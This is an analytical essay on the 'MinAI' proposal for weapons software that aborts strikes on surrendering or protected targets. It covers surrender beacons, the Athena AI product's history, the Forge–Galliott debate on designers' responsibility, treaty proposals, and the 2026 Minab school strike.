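Galliott and Scholz include beacons among the signs of surrender but do not explain how they would work. Sparrow had considered the idea three years earlier. Military units would carry devices that could send an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency, so a weapon would not have to interpret anyone's movements. He thought this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, less plausible for every infantry unit, and "wildly implausible" for insurgents. He also saw that beacons would solve the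 problem for autonomous weapons only if they became the sole way to surrender, which would be disastrous for soldiers whose beacons were lost or broken.

MinAI does not need such a strict rule, because its beacons could supplement the usual signals. But a beacon shows only that someone has switched it on. Troops could switch one on when they heard a drone and off again when the drone left.

Sparrow mentioned that beacons might also protect hospital ships, hospitals and churches, so a seeker would not have to recognise a painted emblem. The International Committee of the Red Cross has worked on a digital emblem, but it would mark the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organisations to protect them from cyber operations.

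Sparrow thought the most promising of the remedies he considered was to use autonomous weapons only where surrender follows clear conventions. Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. Submarines surface and fly a white flag while the crew comes on deck, and warships use flags and lights. A narrow version of MinAI could be designed to recognise these signals. Detecting a reversed turret and open hatches would be far easier for an anti-tank weapon than recognising the gestures of infantry in a city would be for another weapon.

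### Athena AI

Athena AI, made by a Brisbane company of the same name, is the closest thing to a commercial product of the 2018 proposal. The company's founder, Stephen Bornstein, is an engineer and army reserve officer, according to Business News Australia's *SightLine Applications in strategic US defence play by acquiring Brisbane’s Athena AI*. Bornstein and Scholz co-wrote the 2022 case study with Roberson and others.

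Athena checks for signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury. MinAI's list is shorter and has no rule for ordinary civilians. Athena can use a longer list because it only alerts an operator, who can look again if the alarm is false. In a MinAI missile, a false alarm would stop the strike.

A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions on limited intelligence, and the developers then discussed with lawyers, philosophers and human-factors specialists how software might help. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the neural networks' performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. The screen shows operators the AI's confidence and the likelihood of blast damage, and the plan was to train them to know when to cross-check this information.

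Roberson and colleagues give no accuracy figures. They write that the developers can trace each neural network to its training data and to its results on video not used in training, but they do not report those results. They also call improved ethical decision-making a core measure of the project's success, but give no measurement of it. Their article is good evidence of how the team worked, but it does not show how often Athena misses a red cross or mistakes a fighter for a civilian.

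The company's marketing emphasised speed more than compliance with the law. Athena AI's product sheet, *Athena Artificial Intelligence*, says the software was developed to "speed up sensor to effector links", meaning the steps between spotting a target and striking it, and lists better legal compliance as the second benefit. In June 2023 the software processed thermal video from a night flight of the Teal 2, a small military drone. Defense Advancement's *New AI, Computer-Vision Capabilities for Teal 2 Military-Grade Drone* (2023) reported that the software could identify "weapons, humans and other targets at night", along with markers worn by friendly forces.

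Faster targeting is compatible with better protection, since a quick warning is more useful than a slow one. But the ability to find a person at night is as useful for shooting people as for sparing them. MinAI was protective because it could only stop a strike, and Athena does not have that restriction.

SightLine Applications, an American maker of video-processing software, bought Athena in March 2025, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *SightLine Acquires AI Enabled Computer Vision Specialist* (2025). That August, it renamed itself Sightline Intelligence and launched Aided Target Recognition, a product that uses Athena's AI and was intended for US special operations forces and the US Army. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Launches with Software for SOCOM* (2025) lists detection, classification, tracking and decision support among the product's abilities, but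 does not mention protected people or emblems.

Acron Technologies, a defence and aerospace company, bought Sightline in May 2026 (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Defense Portfolio Bolstered Through AI Target Recognition Specialist Acquisition*, 2026). An American supplier of airborne imaging systems has ordered 1,000 licences for Sightline's target-recognition software, with deliveries from June 2026 into 2027 (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Sightline Intelligence Secures Major Edge Processing AiTR Order for Airborne ISR Systems*, 2026).

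Customers can also retrain the Athena models on their own data and add new types of target, as Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Unveils Adaptive Edge AI Tools Upgraded Software* (2026) describes. This could improve recognition of local ambulances or hospital markings. But a retrained model's accuracy depends partly on the customer, so tests of the original would no longer be enough.

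The product sheet mentions outside reviews by Deakin University and by human-factors researchers at the government's Defence Science and Technology Group, but gives no results. In an interview, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Bornstein said the Defence Science and Technology Group had assessed Athena in an exercise with the soldiers who direct air strikes, in which civilians and protected people kept changing roles. He said the software led to faster and more lawful decisions, but gave no numbers. This kind of exercise is the right way to test such software, and the figures would be better evidence than anything else its makers have said about it.

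An experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy gives some reason for doubt, though it tested people's reactions and not Athena's accuracy. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe it in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. Each officer watched 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared carrying either a gun or something harmless, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated Athena's, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong.

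The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In one set of clips, trainees were considerably less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so they more often shot someone who posed no threat. Labels ought to prevent this kind of mistake. But the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the scenes were simple enough for people to trust their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

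If operators ignore such labels in combat, MinAI has an advantage over Athena, because a suppressor works even when no one is paying attention to it. Bornstein described something similar when he told Inside Unmanned Systems that Athena makes it possible to "wave off" a strike if a civilian enters the strike radius. He did not say whether the software could do this by itself or would need a person to act on its warning.

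## Replies and objections, 2021 to 2026

Few people have written about MinAI by name, and most of them are Galliott, Scholz or their co-authors. A 2026 post by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, lists the *Oxford Handbook* chapter among its sources but does not discuss the idea. The nearest thing to a published reply came from John Forge, who debated Galliott in 2021. Other critics write about autonomous weapons in general, and only some of their arguments apply to MinAI.

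### The exchange with John Forge

Galliott and Forge agree that a weapon's designers share responsibility for what it does. Forge distinguishes three kinds of purpose that any artefact can have. The primary purpose of an assault rifle, the one its designer had in mind, is to kill or injure. Stopping someone by threatening to fire it is a derivative purpose, because the threat depends on the rifle's ability to kill. Putting a flower in the barrel is a secondary purpose, unrelated to the design. Forge holds designers responsible for the primary purpose. Galliott adds that they keep some responsibility when their weapon kills innocent people, since they knew it might malfunction or be misused.

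Forge and Galliott disagreed about what designers should do. Forge thinks they should refuse to work on a weapon unless they are guaranteed that every use will be justified. Galliott thinks that people who can build safer weapons ought to. He borrowed a principle from James Garvey, who argued that "can implies ought" when the money or power that would let someone fix a problem also helped to cause it. Defence companies fit this description because they make the weapons that kill people by mistake and employ engineers who could prevent some of the mistakes. Galliott warned that if these companies withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may take over. His examples of what they could build included the 2018 idea of a weapon that aborts when it detects a red cross.

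This fills two gaps in the 2018 argument. It supports the unstated step that people who can prevent grave harm have a duty to do so, and it assigns that duty to manufacturers, their designers and the governments that oversee them. But Garvey's principle covers only those who helped to cause the problem, so it would bind a missile company but not a university laboratory that has never worked on weapons. Galliott also says that obligation grows with power and resources, which would extend the duty more widely, but he does not argue for this claim.

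Forge replied that weapon designs outlive their intended use. Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans, but Soviet forces later used the same design to help crush the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. At least ten countries have produced the Kalashnikov rifle. Forge holds that providing a new means of harm is justified only if there is good reason to think it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, and that no designer can know this about wars that have not started. He thinks Paul Mauser was wrong to design a carbine in 1898, but does not blame him for the massacres that German killing squads committed with it in the 1940s. Forge answered the argument for a duty to build safer weapons by saying that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy.

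The point about designs is a good objection to a new missile, because an army that copies a weapon such as the T-34 gains a new means of killing. It is a poor objection to a suppressor, because copied MinAI software only adds conditions under which an army's missiles abort. An invader that copied it would hit fewer hospitals. Forge could answer that the same research improves targeting, because engineers can retrain software that finds red crosses to find trucks. That is a real drawback, though armies were already developing such software for other reasons.

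Forge's claim about blame is more damaging. If nobody has a duty to prevent harm, then building MinAI is good but optional, which is how Galliott and Scholz described MaxAI. Few people would accept the claim without limits, since it would excuse someone who watched a child drown in a shallow pond. A missile company is also not just a bystander, because it supplies the means of harm and decides which safeguards to leave out. Forge would agree that the company acts wrongly, but because it makes missiles at all. His view offers little guidance on what a company should do if it is going to keep making them.

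In his second turn, Galliott complained that Forge left no room for degrees of responsibility. As Galliott saw it, Forge's view meant that either Kalashnikov was responsible for every death his rifle caused, or designers had to give up their profession, or nobody was responsible for some killings. Forge had already rejected the first option. Galliott also objected that Forge's reasoning would condemn technology in general. He noted that cars kill people too, and that we regulate their design and their drivers without banning new models. He also argued that it could be wrong for a designer to refuse work that the public had sanctioned, and that autonomous weapons might make states more willing to intervene in humanitarian crises, because fewer of their own soldiers would die.

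Forge replied that killing is not the primary purpose of a car or truck, even if a terrorist drives one into a crowd. Weapons are the only artefacts designed to kill, so his argument does not extend to other technology. He added that blame comes in degrees but responsibility does not. This defeats the comparison with cars as Galliott had put it. The exchange ended there, so Galliott could not make the obvious reply that a suppressor's primary purpose is to prevent a killing, which makes it closer to a safety catch than to a rifle under Forge's own scheme.

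Forge did not respond to the argument about humanitarian crises or discuss the weapon that aborts an attack when it detects a red cross, which was the most concrete proposal in front of him. On the less reputable manufacturer, he said only that there would be no such weapons if everyone agreed to a ban, but Galliott was worried about those who would not agree. Galliott had no answer to the T-34 example. A state can inspect the cars it regulates and take them off its roads, but no regulator can control a weapon design once it is used in other countries and later decades.

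### The 2022 principles

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt (2022) made a broader case against a ban in *Taming the Killer Robot*. They instead proposed 11 ethical principles for military AI, drawing on civilian codes and on five principles that the US Department of Defense had adopted. Among other things, the weapons should be explainable, operate within a system of human control and accountability, and remain safe when they malfunction. For malfunctions, they list failsafes that the 2018 article lacked, such as isolating the part of the weapon that controls firing or shutting the weapon down remotely.

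They say that MinAI sums up these principles. Their version adds "policy-identified entities", such as diplomatic bodies, to the things that would make a weapon cancel a human-ordered attack. They argue that MinAI satisfies the three main theories of ethics because a weapon with it has better effects than the same weapon without AI, respects certain rights, and helps soldiers meet their obligations. The claim about effects assumes that false refusals do little harm, but nobody has measured that harm.

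Galliott and colleagues write that a MinAI system would be involved "only in justified uses", but soon concede that it would not guarantee that using lethal force was the most ethical option. They are right to concede this, because an army could fight an unjust war entirely with MinAI missiles and would still be killing people it had no right to kill. Forge had made the same point about guarantees but, unlike Galliott, concluded that designers should stop work.

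They suggest using panels of independent experts to enforce the principles. They cite the publicity around the collapse of Google's AI ethics board, which they say lasted barely more than a week, as evidence that such panels can influence large companies. A panel that had stopped a company from doing something would be a better example.

### Whether a treaty would forbid MinAI

Galliott and colleagues argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would delay weapons that could make war less cruel, keep researchers from collecting the data needed to make such systems trustworthy, hold up talks on regulation, and reward militias that secretly ignored it. They also thought the usual definitions were so vague that a ban would cover either no autonomous technology or all of it, including MinAI.

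The treaty campaigners now want is narrower than that. In August 2026 Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, set out a version of it on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can reliably predict or control, and any designed to target people, and would strictly regulate the rest. He wanted negotiations to open at a CCW review conference in November 2026. More than 120 states had called for a treaty, and the UN General Assembly had adopted its latest resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6.

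Owuamanam mainly objects that when an autonomous weapon kills, nobody has chosen that death in good conscience at the moment it happens. He also argues that powerful states will use these weapons against people who cannot build or resist them. Neither objection applies to a missile that a person has aimed. Because he uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon, his treaty would leave such a missile legal with or without MinAI.

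Owuamanam's treaty would treat MinAI differently if it were fitted to a weapon that chooses its own targets. Galliott and colleagues raise this possibility by calling MinAI an architecture for autonomous weapons, although in their example a human orders the attack. The treaty would prohibit such a weapon if it targeted people, however good its suppressor was. If it targeted only tanks or ships, the treaty would regulate it, and states could make a suppressor a condition of using it. The drafters could remove any doubt about aimed missiles by adding a sentence exempting software that can only stop an attack.

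### Surrender and the law's demands

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. He argues that the rule of distinction mainly governs how commanders use a weapon. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may be unlawful to use near a building site but lawful elsewhere. His argument concerns autonomous weapons in general, but his discussion of surrender also applies to MinAI.

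Sparrow had argued that recognising a surrender means recognising an intention. Wood replies that Article 41 protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the fighter must make the intention clear and the attacker only has to recognise its expression, such as raised hands or a white flag. Wood says that machines can do this reliably and that some already do, but his examples are South Korean defence systems whose abilities he reports as claims. Recognising surrender is also easier for a fixed gun that can call on someone to surrender and wait for a response than for a missile a few seconds from impact.

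Wood's reading makes the engineering look more manageable, but it weakens the legal case for a duty to develop MinAI. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. It does not expect the pilot of a fast jet to see who is wounded, because the pilot cannot, though a soldier clearing a trench often can. Similarly, an army does not break the law just because its missiles cannot detect a white flag. If it bought missiles that could, the information would become available and ignoring it would be harder to excuse. An army that wanted to avoid this stricter standard would therefore have a reason not to buy them.

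Wood comes close to requiring something like MinAI for autonomous weapons. A weapon certain to kill every enemy it attacked would violate the ban on leaving no survivors, so he thinks autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless commanders restrict their use, for example to single strikes that cannot hit the wounded again.

In their *Oxford Handbook* chapter, Galliott and Scholz raise a different problem with surrender, which is that MinAI could lead to combatants being denied surrender technology. For example, if missiles spared anyone carrying a beacon, a commander who wanted his troops to fight to the death could refuse to issue beacons. His soldiers would be in more danger than before if attackers came to expect a beacon from anyone serious about surrendering. The problem would be smaller if the missiles also recognised raised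 hands.

### Human restraint and complacency

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object even to autonomous weapons that follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. Shany and Shereshevsky borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's example of George Orwell, who, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy running along a trench holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and an autonomous weapon would have fired. An army of such weapons might use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

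They value above all the soldier's freedom to choose, which they think matters to the dignity of both the soldier and the person targeted, who can still hope for mercy. An argument from compassion alone would have to account for soldiers' anger and cruelty, which also affect the use of force. They accept that autonomous weapons that greatly reduced suffering might be justified, and that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument.

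This objection hardly applies to MinAI directly. People still decide whether to launch the missile, and any of them can refuse. After launch, an ordinary missile usually offers no further chance of mercy, whereas MinAI adds a small one. The critics' legal point even supports Galliott and Scholz. If no rule of war obliges an army to attack a lawful target, then mistakenly refusing to attack one breaks no such rule, though it may still lead to deaths.

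But MinAI would not have protected Orwell's man, who showed no emblem and did not surrender. If officers came to assume that the missile would abort any strike that was wrong, they might stop asking whether they should attack people like him. Galliott and Scholz list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the consequences of MinAI. An officer who trusts the software has less reason to check a target carefully, and may feel less to blame when something goes wrong.

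Even modest complacency could cancel the benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that an army makes 10 wrongful strikes in every 1,000, and 3 of them hit something on MinAI's list. A perfect suppressor would stop those 3 and leave 7. If officers then relax and make 15 errors, with the same share on the list, the suppressor stops 4.5 on average and leaves 10.5, slightly more than the original 10 without a suppressor. The benefit disappears once errors rise by about 43%. The smaller the share of errors the list covers, the less complacency it takes to cancel the benefit.

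### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Some reports put the death toll as high as 175.

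The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings come from officials who spoke to reporters. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) summarised the American reporting that September and noted that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

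Years earlier, American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, and by 2018 brightly coloured walls and a football pitch were visible. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Wall Street Journal (2026), in an article translated by the Russian site InoSMI, reported that the Pentagon had received a warning before the strike about inaccurate data. According to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece, CNN reported that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database.

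Investigators also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, Maven Smart System, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson told reporters that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Soon after the strike, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that it showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The later accounts point to an error that was in the records long before the strike and that neither people nor software caught.

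A symbol detector would probably not have helped, because schools have no widely used protective emblem like the red cross. Developers could train software to detect coloured walls and football pitches, but military bases have football pitches too. The software would also have to identify what a building was for, which goes well beyond recognising a few symbols.

Galliott and Scholz also proposed a list of protected places, which could have stopped the strike only if the school was on it. If the army had compiled the list from the same database as its targets, the school would have been missing for the same reason it was a target. A list from another source, such as local maps or the analyst's 2019 note, would have contradicted the target file. Since the planners thought the building was military, a school there would have been unexpected, and a MinAI missile would have aborted.

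The best time for this check was before launch, because the facts in Minab had changed years before the strike, whereas the train on the bridge appeared seconds before impact. Connecting the analyst's system to the main database would have cost less than fitting new software to missiles and would have given planners the chance to remove the school from the target list. An automatic check would still have been useful given the pace of this war. Ethics Unwrapped, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the United States hit more targets in the first 100 hours than its coalition had hit in the first six months of bombing the Islamic State group.

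The reported reliance on Maven is also the clearest real example of the complacency that Galliott and Scholz listed. Officers trusted the software to catch a kind of error that its maker says it was not responsible for catching. A missile with MinAI could lead to the same mistake, especially if officers knew that it would not strike protected places but did not know which schools were on its list.
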